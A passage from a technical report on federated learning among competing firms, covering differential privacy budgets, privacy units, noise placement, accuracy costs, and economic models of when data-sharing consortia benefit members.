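At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise may still defeat every attack researchers have tried, but a company is then relying on the weakness of known attacks. At ε = 1 or below, the guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever else the attacker knows. It also holds whatever people later do with the model, such as copying it or training it further on other data.

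### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

The usual way to train with differential privacy is a modified form of ordinary training called DP-SGD. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, used it for a simulated group of banks. Each training step works as follows:

1. The bank computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
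2. It shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed bound *C*. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ (sigma) is the noise multiplier.
4. It divides the result by the number of records and adjusts the weights.

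For example, the gradient (3, 4) has a norm of 5. With *C* = 1, the second step, called clipping, multiplies it by one-fifth to give (0.6, 0.8). No record, however unusual, can then change the total by more than *C*, so the bank knows how much noise to add to hide any one record.

Each step uses the data again and reveals a little more, so ε grows during training. Engineers treat the largest ε they will accept as a budget. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, use a formula that converts the noise multiplier into ε. In a slightly more general form, it is

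$$\varepsilon=\min_{\alpha>1}\left[\frac{s^2\,T\alpha}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}-\frac{\ln\delta+\ln\alpha}{\alpha-1}\right]$$

*T* is the number of steps, and α is a number that engineers vary to find the lowest bound. The factor *s* is 1 if the guarantee covers adding or removing a unit of data, and 2 if it covers replacing one unit with any other, because a replacement can reverse a contribution of length *C* and so move the total by 2*C*.

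With a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, one step gives an ε of about 4.7 for removal and 10.7 for replacement. So even one step could leave an attacker 99% sure. For removal, ε rises to about 19 after ten steps and 96 after a hundred. It grows more slowly than the number of steps because the random losses partly offset each other. To keep ε within 4.7 over ten steps, a company has to raise the multiplier to √10, or about 3.2.

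These figures assume that every unit takes part in every step. In DP-SGD, each step normally uses a random batch that leaves out most records, so the privacy loss per record is smaller at each step. A company in a small consortium usually takes part in every round, so the privacy loss for its dataset as a whole is not reduced in this way.

### One record or a whole company

The definition does not specify the unit by which the two datasets differ, which could be one payment, one customer with all their payments, or everything a company contributes. Two consortia can both announce ε = 1 but promise very different levels of privacy if they use different units.

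To protect single records, each company clips its gradients and adds noise as it trains on its own data, and every local step uses up some of the privacy budget. To protect its whole dataset, a company trains as usual and then clips its finished update, and noise is added to the updates. Rangwala and colleagues note that the amount of local training then doesn't affect the budget, because each company releases only one update per round.

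Suppose ten companies hold a million records between them and train a model with a million weights, using a noise multiplier of 1. In one step, the noise on each weight's total has a typical size of *C*, so the noise across all the weights has a norm of *C* × √1,000,000, or 1,000*C*. This is the same whether the companies protect individual records or whole companies. They then divide the total by the number of units they protect, which is a million for records or ten for companies.

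| Privacy unit | Units in the average | Noise on the total | Noise on the average | Largest possible average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's dataset | 10 | 1,000*C* | 100*C* | *C* |
| One record | 1,000,000 | 1,000*C* | 0.001*C* | *C* |

With companies as the unit, the noise is at least a hundred times as large as the signal, and the model learns nothing useful. The noise falls to about a thousandth of the largest possible signal when records are the unit, because one contribution is much easier to hide among a million than among ten. ε for removal is 4.7 in both rows, which is a weak guarantee. Lowering it to about 1 requires a multiplier of 4, which raises the noise to 400*C* for companies but only 0.004*C* for records.

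Strong protection for individual records does not amount to protection for the company that holds them. If a procedure guarantees ε = 1 for one record, it guarantees only ε = 2 for two records together and ε = 100,000 for 100,000 records, which is no guarantee in practice.

The same problem affects customers on a smaller scale. A guarantee that covers a single payment gives much weaker protection to a customer who has made 200. A customer may also have accounts at several of the banks, and if three banks each guarantee ε = 1 for that customer, the combined ε can reach 3. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore defines a unit of privacy that covers all of one person's data at every organisation in the group.

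In *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) argue that groups of organisations should normally protect individual records and let each member choose its own ε. They point out that privacy law usually concerns the patients or customers in the data, and that members in different places face different rules. Company-level protection, which conceals whether a company took part, also reduces accuracy more when the group is small. Some laws may require organisations to disclose that they take part, which would leave little reason to conceal it.

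This reasoning suits hospitals better than rival manufacturers. Brunner and Montuoro expect a manufacturer to care even more about protecting the overall statistics and trends in its data than about protecting single data points. The privacy unit that the law requires does not cover those statistics and trends.

Statistical agencies have a similar difficulty with business data. According to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), privacy methods for people aim to mask unusual individuals, but in business data the unusual cases are the large companies. A method that hid them would also hide much of the economy that the statistics describe. A consortium has the same problem when one member supplies a third of the data, because the others want to benefit from that contribution.

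Buyers of privacy software may not notice whether a guarantee covers individual people or a company's data as a whole. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could re-identify an individual in a database. The vendor could keep that promise and still leave a company's customer mix exposed. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge such promises.

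### Who adds the noise

The coordinator can add the noise after it receives the updates. This takes the least noise, but the coordinator sees every exact update first, and the companies have to trust it to add the noise. If each company instead adds the full amount before sending its update, nobody else sees the exact one. The average then contains independent noise from all ten companies, which partly cancels, so the total noise is √10 (about 3.2) times as large as when the coordinator adds it.

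Secure aggregation offers a way around this. Each company adds only a share of the noise, 1/√10 of the full amount, and then masks its update. One share would protect an update poorly on its own, but the coordinator sees only the total, in which the shares combine to the full amount. For company-level protection in the example above, the results are:

| Who adds the noise | Noise each company adds, per weight | Noise on the average | What the coordinator sees |
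|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | None | 100*C* | Every exact update |
| Each company, in full | *C* | 316*C* | Every update with full noise |
| Each company, a share under secure aggregation | 0.32*C* | 100*C* | The total with full noise |

When each company adds only a share of the noise, its privacy depends on the others. If four of the ten collude, they can subtract their own noise from the total, leaving only 77% of the intended noise to protect the other six. Companies can prepare for this by adding larger shares, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. A member could also leave out its noise to improve the model, and the masks would make this hard to notice.

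Sealed hardware allows one program to add noise once to updates that no person can see. Google switched from shares of noise to this method for its phone keyboard. Daly and colleagues explain that the new system collects all the data before training begins, so it can use every phone's data equally often and at the widest possible intervals. This schedule gives a more accurate model for the same ε. Companies would gain less from it, since they are nearly always available.

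When each company adds its own noise to protect its records, averaging across companies reduces the noise. In the example above, if each of the ten companies has 100,000 records, the noise on one company's average gradient is 0.01*C*, and averaging across the group reduces it to about 0.003*C*. Liu and colleagues found in a test with road-sensor data that joint training could beat training alone for this reason, even though training alone worked better when no one added noise. They assume that a company training alone also protects its own model with noise. A company that keeps its model in-house may see no need for noise, and then the comparison favours training alone.

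Members may also want different levels of protection. Under the classic approach to company-level privacy, everyone must accept the noise that the strictest member requires. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2025) proposes grouping members by the ε they require and dropping less important weights so that fewer weights need noise.

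The structure of a consortium can have a similar effect. Rangwala and colleagues consider banks that report to a coordinator in their own country, which passes on only the national total. A bank is well hidden if its country has many members, but a country's only member is protected only by its own noise. In a simulated group with regions of 60, 20, 8, 4 and 4 members, accuracy on images was 69.5% when every member added the noise that the smallest regions needed. Adjusting the noise to each region raised accuracy to 84.3%, with the same ε for the least protected members. But members of large regions lost their extra protection, and the average ε rose from 0.37 to 0.99. Their regional coordinators also saw updates with less noise, unless the members used secure aggregation.

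### The cost in accuracy

Experiments with simulated organisations are consistent with the arithmetic. Roth and colleagues, who include staff of J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and the Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks with 200,000 invented payments each. They trained a small neural network to spot fraud, using differential privacy to protect individual payments. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught. A perfect score is 1.

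Rangwala and colleagues used differential privacy to protect each organisation's whole dataset in a group of 96, over ten rounds of training. The tasks were to sort images or news articles into two classes, so guessing would score about 50%. The organisations were split into six equal regions, and the privacy guarantee given by ε holds only against observers who see no more than the regional totals.

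| Experiment | Members | Privacy unit | ε | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud, Roth and colleagues | 5 | One payment | 50 | 0.920 | 0.889 |
| | | | 10 | 0.920 | 0.879 |
| | | | 1 | 0.920 | 0.791 |
| Images, Rangwala and colleagues | 96 | One organisation's dataset | 0.99 | 97.2% | 82.9% |
| News articles, Rangwala and colleagues | 96 | One organisation's dataset | 0.99 | 93.8% | 75.8% |

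The fraud results look encouraging for record-level protection. Banks that trained alone without noise scored only 0.643 on average after 20 rounds, so a joint model with ε = 1 could still be well worth having. However, the researchers gave each bank only some types of fraud, which makes joint training look especially useful, and the frauds followed simple rules. They call the guarantee at ε = 10 strong, but the definition at that level allows a 22,000-fold ratio. The guarantee is stronger at ε = 1, but the loss is three times as large as at ε = 10. Roth and colleagues warn that even a drop of 0.04 would noticeably affect a bank with many transactions.

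Company-level protection harms performance more than the accuracy figures suggest. On images, the error rate rose about sixfold, from 2.8% to 17.1%. Even this result required a favourable design, in which the organisations started from a large pretrained model and adjusted only a final layer of 66 weights. With a final layer of 258 weights, in groups with unequal regions, accuracy under uniform noise fell by another 3 to 4 points. A network of about 500,000 weights trained from scratch did no better than guessing. With a small final layer, accuracy approached the noise-free level at an ε of about 10, where the privacy guarantee is weak.

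Most consortia of rivals are also much smaller than 96. With ten members, the same ε would mean roughly three to ten times as much noise relative to the signal, depending on who adds the noise. In an experiment on search engines in *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), a system with 10 participants performed poorly at ε = 4.5, while systems with 100 or 1,000 lost little or nothing. Each participant contributed only two searches per update, so the smallest group had too little data as well as too few members. Companies have far more data, but this hardly helps under company-level protection, which counts each company as one unit.

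Company-level differential privacy therefore seems practical mainly when a fairly large group of companies is adapting a small part of an existing model. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY would have been a very small group for it.

### Can noise hide a trade secret?

Differential privacy protects only some of a company's secrets. Record-level protection with a low ε limits what a rival can learn about a single record, such as a compound, but it does not hide a pattern across many records, because it is designed to let models learn such patterns.

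For example, a bank with 300,000 customers, 90,000 of whom have a certain kind of loan, might publish the number of these borrowers with differential privacy for each customer at ε = 1. A standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1.4 customers. A rival then knows that 30% of the bank's customers have such a loan, to within a thousandth of a percentage point, but cannot tell whether any particular customer does. If the bank instead protects its whole dataset, the noise has to hide a count that could be anything from 0 to 300,000. Its typical size is then about 420,000, which hides the share of borrowers but makes the published number useless.

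*Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains why differential privacy can fail to hide properties of a whole dataset. The noise usually averages out to zero, so an outsider can still estimate the mean of the data without bias. In the paper's example, a cloud company shares records of how its computers perform but wants to hide what proportion of each type of server it owns, which no single record contains. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) adds that the definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, while a property attack targets the population that the records come from.

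Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) support this argument with experiments in *QuanText*. They used differential privacy, with ε between 1 and 4, to generate artificial tweets and medical conversations from real ones. An attacker then used a language model to count how many of the artificial texts had some property, such as a negative tone or a particular diagnosis. The attacker's estimates of the proportions in the real data had consistently small errors, which hardly changed with ε. These tests concern published text rather than jointly trained models, but they suggest that a company can't hide the patterns in its data just by choosing a somewhat lower ε for each record.

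*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little risk to privacy, since a general fact about a dataset rarely reveals anything about a particular person, although it may embarrass the organisation that trained the model. The paper notes a possible exception in federated learning, when one participant's data concerns only a few people. The argument is sound for customers' privacy, but it does not address competition. A bank's rival may have no interest in any one customer and still profit from knowing the bank's customer mix or default rate.

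Company-level differential privacy does cover such facts, because it limits how much the model depends on anything in a company's dataset. Rangwala and colleagues calculated this limit for the proportion of an organisation's records that belong to a sensitive class. In their simulation, the noisy updates could remove little more than 1% of an observer's uncertainty about the proportion. However, data from other organisations in the same region already removed about 38%, because neighbouring organisations resembled each other. Adding noise to a company's updates cannot stop a rival from drawing conclusions about that company from the rival's own business.

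Researchers have therefore looked for methods that protect a chosen fact and leave the rest of the data usable. Lin and colleagues show that requiring similar outputs from datasets that differ in that fact can take unlimited noise. Two datasets with different means, for example, may also differ widely in how spread out their values are, so a company hiding the mean would have to hide the spread too. Narrower definitions restrict which datasets have to produce similar outputs. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested one such approach, which made a property attack less accurate and kept the results much more useful than extending record-level privacy to a whole group of records.

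QuanText changes the data by randomly picking one of several mixes close to the true one and having a language model rewrite the texts to match. At the strictest setting, the attacker's estimates were off by about 10 percentage points instead of 1, while a combined score for the usefulness of the texts fell from 0.85 to 0.77. A company could train on the rewritten texts without weakening the protection. But it has to decide in advance which facts to hide, and the guarantee holds only if the language model follows its instructions exactly and the style of the texts reveals little about those facts.

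## When does training with a rival pay, even if nothing leaks?

Even if no member of a consortium could learn anything about another's data, a company would have to work out whether it would gain more from a better model than it would lose by strengthening its rivals. In several simple models of this choice, companies with similar amounts of data usually gain from training together, while a company with far more data than its rivals often loses.

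### A larger firm and a smaller one

In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, profit is market share times precision, their term for the probability that a visitor buys. More precise firms attract more visitors. The market share of firm *i* is

$$m_i=\frac{p_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,r}+p_0}$$

Here *p_i* is the firm's precision, the sum covers all the firms that might share data, and *p_0* is the attractiveness of everyone else in the market. The exponent *r* measures how strongly customers respond to differences in precision.

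Suppose two firms have precisions of 0.80 and 0.60, there are no outside firms, and *r* = 2. The squared precisions are 0.64 and 0.36, so the firm with more data serves 64% of customers and earns 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.512. The other firm earns 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.216. Together they could train a model with a precision of 0.81.

| Arrangement | Larger firm's precision | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's precision | Smaller firm's profit |
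|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.60 | 0.216 |
| Both receive the joint model | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| The smaller firm receives a weaker model | 0.81 | 0.518 | 0.6075 | 0.219 |

If both firms receive the joint model, they split the market evenly. The smaller firm's profit rises by 88% and the larger firm's falls by 21%, so the larger firm refuses. It would refuse even a better joint model, because with identical models it would still have only half the customers. Even a perfect model would earn it only 0.5, less than it earns alone.

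Two equal firms have no such conflict. If both go from 0.70 to 0.81, each keeps half the market and its profit rises about 16%, from 0.35 to 0.405.

The larger firm's loss depends on how much customers care about precision and who else is in the market. With *r* = 1, customers care less about precision, and the loss shrinks to 11%. Competition from outside firms also reduces the loss, because a better model then attracts their customers as well as the partner's. With *r* = 2, the larger firm starts to gain once outsiders serve about 88% of the market. Two regional banks that compete mainly with national ones may therefore have more reason to train together than two market leaders.

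### Similar products and hard problems

Tsoy and Konstantinov split the decision into three parts, each of which a company can adapt to its own industry. A market model describes what customers buy and how firms set prices or output. A data-impact model describes how much a firm's predictions improve with extra data, which lowers its costs or makes its product more useful. A collaboration scheme describes how the firms negotiate, for example whether they must share everything or nothing.

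In their own analysis, the price a firm can charge falls as it or its rival sells more:

$$\text{price}_i = 1-q_i-\gamma\,q_j$$

The *q*s are the quantities sold, and γ (gamma) measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for interchangeable ones. Data lowers a firm's unit cost, which is *a* + *b*/*n^β* with *n* records. Here *a* is the unit cost with a perfect model, and *b* sets how much data can reduce the cost. A low β (beta) means the learning task is hard, so the cost falls slowly toward *a* as data accumulates.

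Each firm then chooses how much to produce, taking into account what its rival will do. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. Comparing equilibrium profits with and without sharing, Tsoy and Konstantinov find that firm *i* gains if

$$(2-\gamma)\left(\frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{(n_i+n_j)^{\beta}}\right)>\gamma\left(\frac{1}{n_j^{\beta}}-\frac{1}{n_i^{\beta}}\right)$$

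The left side is the firm's own cost saving, and the right side is the cost advantage over its rival that it gives up. A firm with less data has no advantage to give up, so it always gains. Whether the two firms share therefore depends on the one with more data, which wants a partner that brings enough data. The table shows how much the condition requires and includes a version for firms that compete by setting prices.

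| Similarity of products, γ | Firms choose quantities, easier task (β = 1) | Firms choose quantities, harder task (β = 0.5) | Firms choose prices, easier task (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 17% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 63% | 87% |

*Smallest dataset a rival must bring, as a percentage of the firm's own, for sharing to pay.*

Price competition makes sharing less attractive because a rival with lower costs can undercut the firm. The effect is stronger when the firms' products are similar, since a rival's lower costs do little harm if its product appeals to different customers.

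The larger firm has more reason to share on a harder task because it still has a lot to learn. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rival has 65% as much data. On the easier task, sharing removes 39% of the larger firm's data-dependent cost, but the advantage it gives up equals 54% of that cost. On the harder task, the figures are 22% and 24%. The condition gives the saving slightly more weight than the lost advantage, which is enough to make the larger firm share on the harder task but not on the easier one. In the table, though, difficulty moves the threshold by only 4 to 6 percentage points, while similarity moves it by about 45.

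The larger firm may be willing to share some of its data even if it won't share all of it. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains, a standard model of bargaining. The smaller firm then shares all its data. Under their formula, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the larger firm shares about 14% of its data if its rival has half as much, and about 0.1% if its rival has a tenth as much. The formula is an approximation for when the model affects only a small part of a firm's costs.

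### Holding on to market share

Managers may judge a joint project by its effect on market share, as Wu and Yu (2021) assume in *MarS-FL*. Wu and Yu call a market δ-stable if federated learning reduces no firm's share by more than δ (delta), and they work out how to divide the improvement among firms to keep the market stable.

Some customers stay with their firm, some leave the market, and the rest reconsider their choice. Those who reconsider and newly arrived customers split among the firms in proportion to how much each firm's model has improved.

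Suppose two firms serve 70 and 30 customers. Of each firm's customers, 80% are loyal, 2% leave and 18% reconsider, and 10 new customers arrive. The market grows to 108 customers, 28 of whom either firm could win. The larger firm has 56 loyal customers and needs 75.6 to keep its 70% share, so it must win 19.6 of the 28, which requires 70% of the total improvement. If each firm can tolerate losing two percentage points of market share, the larger needs 62% of the improvement and the smaller needs 22%. That leaves about 15% to divide freely, which Wu and Yu call the market's friendliness to federated learning. Friendliness rises with customer loyalty and falls when the market grows faster, because growth adds customers whom either firm could win.

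With an ordinary joint model, by contrast, the larger firm in the earlier example gets less than 5% of the improvement, because its precision rises by 0.01 while the smaller firm's rises by 0.21. Under these rules, the larger firm's market share would fall from 70% to 53%.

This probably exaggerates the danger to a market leader. Customers in the model choose the firm that has improved most, whereas real customers are more likely to choose whichever is best now. Market share is also an imperfect guide to profit. In the growing market above, a firm whose share slips from 70% to 68% still gains customers, going from 70 to 73. Tsoy and Konstantinov add that the framework does not explain how better models affect the market, so it can be used to judge a collaboration only after the fact.

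### Dividing the gains equally

Colin-Mourre and colleagues look for data-sharing contracts that every firm would sign. A contract is Pareto-optimal if no other contract would make any firm better off without making another worse off. They prove that a contract is Pareto-optimal exactly when at least one firm receives everybody's data. If no firm has all the data, the firms can exchange more of it in proportions that make at least one firm better off and none worse off.

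A firm may still reject a Pareto-optimal contract. Giving both firms the 0.81 model is Pareto-optimal and produces the highest total profit, but the larger firm would rather train alone. Colin-Mourre and colleagues therefore propose equal-gain contracts, which raise every firm's precision by the same factor. In the example, the larger firm goes from 0.80 to 0.81, a factor of 1.0125, and the smaller firm receives just enough data to go from 0.60 to 0.6075. Their market shares stay at 64% and 36%, and both profits rise by 1.25%.

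In general, equal-gain contracts keep the firms' market shares in the same proportions, so none takes customers from another. The best such contract is Pareto-optimal and gives all the data to the firm that started with the most. The proof that firms gain nothing by under-reporting their data assumes that extra records bring diminishing returns.

Under this agreement, the smaller firm contributes all its data but gains only 0.003, compared with the 0.189 it would have gained from the full joint model. With no outside firms, every firm's percentage gain equals the improvement in the largest firm's precision, which is small if that firm already has plenty of data. A smaller firm might do better with partners its own size.

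To estimate realistic gains, Colin-Mourre and colleagues trained models on up to 20,000 bookings from the travel site Expedia to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would choose. They then divided the 20,000 bookings among 2 to 10 imaginary firms and applied the best equal-gain contract. Profits rose by 8% with two very unequal firms and an easier task that allowed the model five guesses, and by up to 68% with several similar firms and only one guess.

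These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Only the link between data and accuracy came from Expedia's records, and the formula above determined which firm customers chose. Gains rose with the number of firms partly because a fixed amount of data was split among them, so even the largest firm had less when there were more firms. Extra data probably improves accuracy less for companies that already have millions of records.

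### One model for everyone

An equal-gain contract requires the smaller firm to end up with a weaker model, but ordinary federated learning gives every member the same model. Wu and Yu remark that this design does not suit competitors. Colin-Mourre and colleagues avoid the problem by having firms send copies of their data to a trusted central pool, which returns a different amount to each. This means the data no longer stays within each firm.

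A consortium cannot easily fix this by withholding the final model from some members. Each company needs the current weights to compute its update, so by the last round every member already has a model almost as good as the final one. The consortium could in principle train the model inside sealed hardware, where nobody can see the weights, and then release a different version to each member.

Better privacy alone therefore does not persuade a company with much more data than its rivals to join. Secure aggregation hides its updates but leaves the 21% loss in the example unchanged. Noise from differential privacy does not help either. If noise reduced the joint model's precision to 0.79, the larger firm would keep using its own model at 0.80, but would earn only 0.405 because the smaller firm would have nearly caught up. Tsoy and Konstantinov likewise conclude that firms may decline federated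 learning even when they have no privacy concerns.

Members could instead all use the same model and compensate the larger firm with money. In the example, the larger firm loses 0.107 and the smaller one gains 0.189, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. *Cooperate to Compete* proposes such payments. In each pair of members, the one with the weaker model pays in proportion to the performance gap between their models multiplied by how strongly they compete. The payments add up to zero, so the consortium needs no outside money.

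The payment rate must not exceed what the weaker member earns from its rival's contribution, or that member would do better to leave. At a rate equal to those earnings, the payment exactly cancels the stronger member's loss from competition. In simulations with standard image datasets, higher payments led members to contribute more and raised their combined benefit. But members must first agree on how strongly they compete and how much each contributes, and both are easy to dispute.

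### When better models lower prices

Colin-Mourre and colleagues assume that firms compete only on the quality of their predictions. This assumption fits search engines, which are free, and hotel sites, where the hotels set the prices. In other markets, better data can raise or lower prices. *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024) describes two firms for which better data raises both the price they can charge and demand for their products.

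Joint training can also push prices down so far that even equal firms lose. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) studies firms whose machines improve with use, such as warehouse robots. When two firms pool the data from their robots, both become more productive, and the extra output lowers the price. When each firm has a fixed number of robots and runs them at full capacity, pooling pays only if it raises the industry's total revenue.

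Suppose two firms sell at a price equal to 100 minus their total output. If pooling raises each firm's output from 15 to 20, the price falls from 70 to 60 and each firm's revenue rises from 1,050 to 1,200. If it raises output from 25 to 32, the price falls from 50 to 36 and revenue drops from 1,250 to 1,152. The result depends on the elasticity of demand, because pooling raises revenue only where a 1% price cut increases sales by more than 1%. Tong and Manea conclude that sharing is least likely to pay in markets for necessities, since people buy similar amounts at any price.

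A version of the model in which firms choose how many robots to buy had to be solved numerically, but it showed the same pattern. Equal firms gained from pooling data when the market could absorb more output and lost when it could not. The firms in the model pool deployment data rather than use federated learning, but the argument applies to any jointly trained model that makes production cheaper.

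An extension by Tsoy and Konstantinov supports the same conclusion. It considers interchangeable products on which customers always spend a fixed share of their income. Lower costs then cannot increase the industry's revenue, and the firm with more data never gains from sharing. Under their formula, two equal firms earn the same whether or not they share data.

A company that competes for customers may also prefer a slightly less accurate model that succeeds where its rivals fail. Firms with the same model make the same mistakes, so a customer served badly by one has no reason to try another. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that providers competing for market share must consider more than accuracy, and proposes a training method that takes competitors into account.

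### When the firms' data differ

The models so far count a firm's records as if all the firms drew them from the same population. But a small rival may hold the records that a larger firm lacks. In Roth and colleagues' fraud simulation, the banks filled gaps in each other's data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) instead makes a record's value depend on who supplies it, because each participant mainly wants a model that works on its own data.

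Differences do not always make sharing more attractive. Tsoy and Konstantinov extend their taxi example to two firms whose average journey times differ. The less alike the firms are, the less each learns from the other's trips. But the larger firm's cost saving and the advantage it gives up shrink in the same proportion, so its decision stays the same. It should share if its rival has at least √(γ/2) times as much data, which gives the 22%, 50% and 67% in the table above. This result comes from a very simple task, estimating an average, and may not hold for tasks in which rare cases matter.

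They also consider firms that gain different amounts from the same data. A firm is more willing to share if its own model is poor or its rival's is good, and less willing if its rival could cut costs more with the same data. A data-rich company with outdated software might therefore refuse to train with a smaller rival that can start using a better model immediately.

The most useful data often belongs to direct rivals, so a company may find few partners that have useful data but different customers.

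### More than two firms

A market leader can lose more by training with several weaker rivals than with one. In the earlier example, with *r* = 2 and no outside firms, a leader at 0.80 loses 21% by sharing a 0.81 model with one rival at 0.60. With two such rivals it loses 28%, because it ends up with a third of the market instead of half.

Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated markets of three or four firms with randomly chosen amounts of data. The largest firm proposed a group first, and the group formed only if every invited firm agreed. Averaged across 10,000 runs for each setting, groups were smaller when products were more similar or the task was easier, the same pattern as with two firms.

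They also analysed an agreement that any firm may join, in which members share data only with each other. A firm always wants to join a group that has more data than it does, so the members are all the firms below a certain size, and the largest may stay out. A consortium with open membership could attract most of an industry and still lack the industry's best source of data.

In Tong and Manea's calculations for equal firms, having more competitors slightly increased the gain from pooling where demand was elastic and reduced it where the market was approaching saturation.

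A leader also has to consider what its rivals will do without it. The leader with two rivals earns 0.376 if everyone trains alone and 0.27 if all three share the 0.81 model. If the rivals train together without it and reach 0.70, its profit falls to 0.316, which is still more than it would earn by joining. It gains from joining only if the rivals could get above 0.79 together without it, almost matching its own model.

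Even companies that would all gain from training together may not start. When a pool forms only if both firms agree, as in Tong and Manea's model, both refusing is always a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to refuse gains nothing by agreeing.

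## How does privacy protection change what companies contribute?

A company that joins a consortium still decides how useful to make its updates. It can add noise for privacy, train on only part of its data, or send updates that are almost useless. Each choice makes the shared model worse for everyone, which a company may accept when the other members are its competitors.

### A game about noise

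Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, treat this decision as a game between two companies that train a model together. Company *n* chooses a level of protection *p_n* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). It tries to maximise its utility, or net benefit:

$$u_n = B_n\, b\big(\theta_n,\ \Phi_n(p_1,p_2)\big) - C_n\, c(p_n)$$

Here *θ_n* is the model's error if the company trains alone, and *Φ_n* is the error after joint training, which rises when either company adds protection. The benefit *b* is the reduction in error, or zero if there is none. The leakage *c* falls from 1 without protection to 0 with complete protection. *B_n* and *C_n* are the weights the company puts on accuracy and leakage, respectively. The game leaves out competition loss, since neither company in it minds if the other improves.

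The "price of privacy" is the share of the possible improvement that the companies give up:

$$\text{price} = 1-\frac{\text{total improvement at the equilibrium}}{\text{total improvement with no protection}}$$

As in Tong and Manea's model, mutual refusal is always a Nash equilibrium. Here, refusal means choosing complete protection, so both companies effectively train alone, at a price of 1. Whether a better equilibrium exists depends mainly on the ratio of *C_n* to *B_n*.

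Pejó and colleagues divided about a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users between two imaginary companies. Without privacy protection, joint training beat training alone however they divided the users. The company with less data gained more, so it could add more noise before its gain disappeared.

With an equal split and no protection, joint training reduced the error by just under 1%. When one company added noise to each rating with ε = 4, the total gain fell by only 6.6%. The researchers count ε = 4 as removing a fifth of the leakage, a convention that affects the results. The table applies their figures to a company that puts a weight of 1 on accuracy and whose partner adds no noise.

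| Weight on leakage | Net benefit without noise | Net benefit with ε = 4 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | Train together without noise |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.44 | Train together with noise |
| 1.1 | −0.11 | 0.04 | Train together with noise |
| 1.3 | −0.31 | −0.12 | Train alone, for a net benefit of 0 |

In the third row, a company that would otherwise refuse joins because it can add noise. The companies could also protect themselves by leaving out some of their ratings, but each contributed either all of them or none.

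When both companies cared moderately about leakage, both chose ε = 4 and the price of privacy was 13%. When either cared a lot, both trained alone. The calculation started from no protection and let the companies adjust their protection in turn. Starting from stronger protection led more of them to train alone, so a consortium's default settings may affect whether companies train together.

At ε = 4, an attacker who starts out 50% sure of what the noise is meant to hide could still become 98% sure. The companies in this game therefore either accept weak protection or do not train together.

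In a further test, on Netflix ratings, each company's own best choice left both worse off. In equilibrium both added noise at ε = 4 and had net benefits of 0.14 and 0.06, compared with 0.21 and 0.07 without noise. Each still added noise because it kept all the protection while its partner bore part of the loss. Companies in this position would do better to agree on a noise level in advance.

### When noise cancels the gain

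The amount of noise that makes joint training pointless depends on the number of companies. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simple task in which *N* companies estimate the same average, such as the mean length of a taxi ride. Each sends the mean of its own records plus noise, and the coordinator averages the messages. Each company then subtracts its own noise from the result.

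Let *K* be the variance of each company's noise divided by the variance of its own estimate. Relative to working alone, the expected squared error of the joint average is

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{(N-1)K}{N^2}$$

This reaches 1 when *K* = *N*, so a small group has less room for noise than a large one. A company can do better by giving the noisy average less weight and its own data more. With the best weights, the relative error is (1 + *K*)/(*N* + *K*). For three companies, the results are:

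| Noise, *K* | Error with the joint average | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 22.56 | 0.98 |

*Expected squared error, where 1 is the error of a company working alone.*

The result again depends largely on the privacy unit. Suppose each company has 100,000 records with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and wants ε = 1. With a standard method, adding enough noise to hide one record gives a *K* of about 0.0002, which has almost no effect, while adding enough to hide the whole dataset gives a *K* of about 2.4 million, which makes joint training no better than training alone.

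### Noise that hurts a rival

Unlike Pejó and colleagues, Dorner and colleagues account for a company's desire to make its rivals' models worse. In their game, a company's reward is the average squared error of its rivals minus λ (lambda) times its own squared error. A company with a low λ cares more about damaging its rivals' models than about improving its own.

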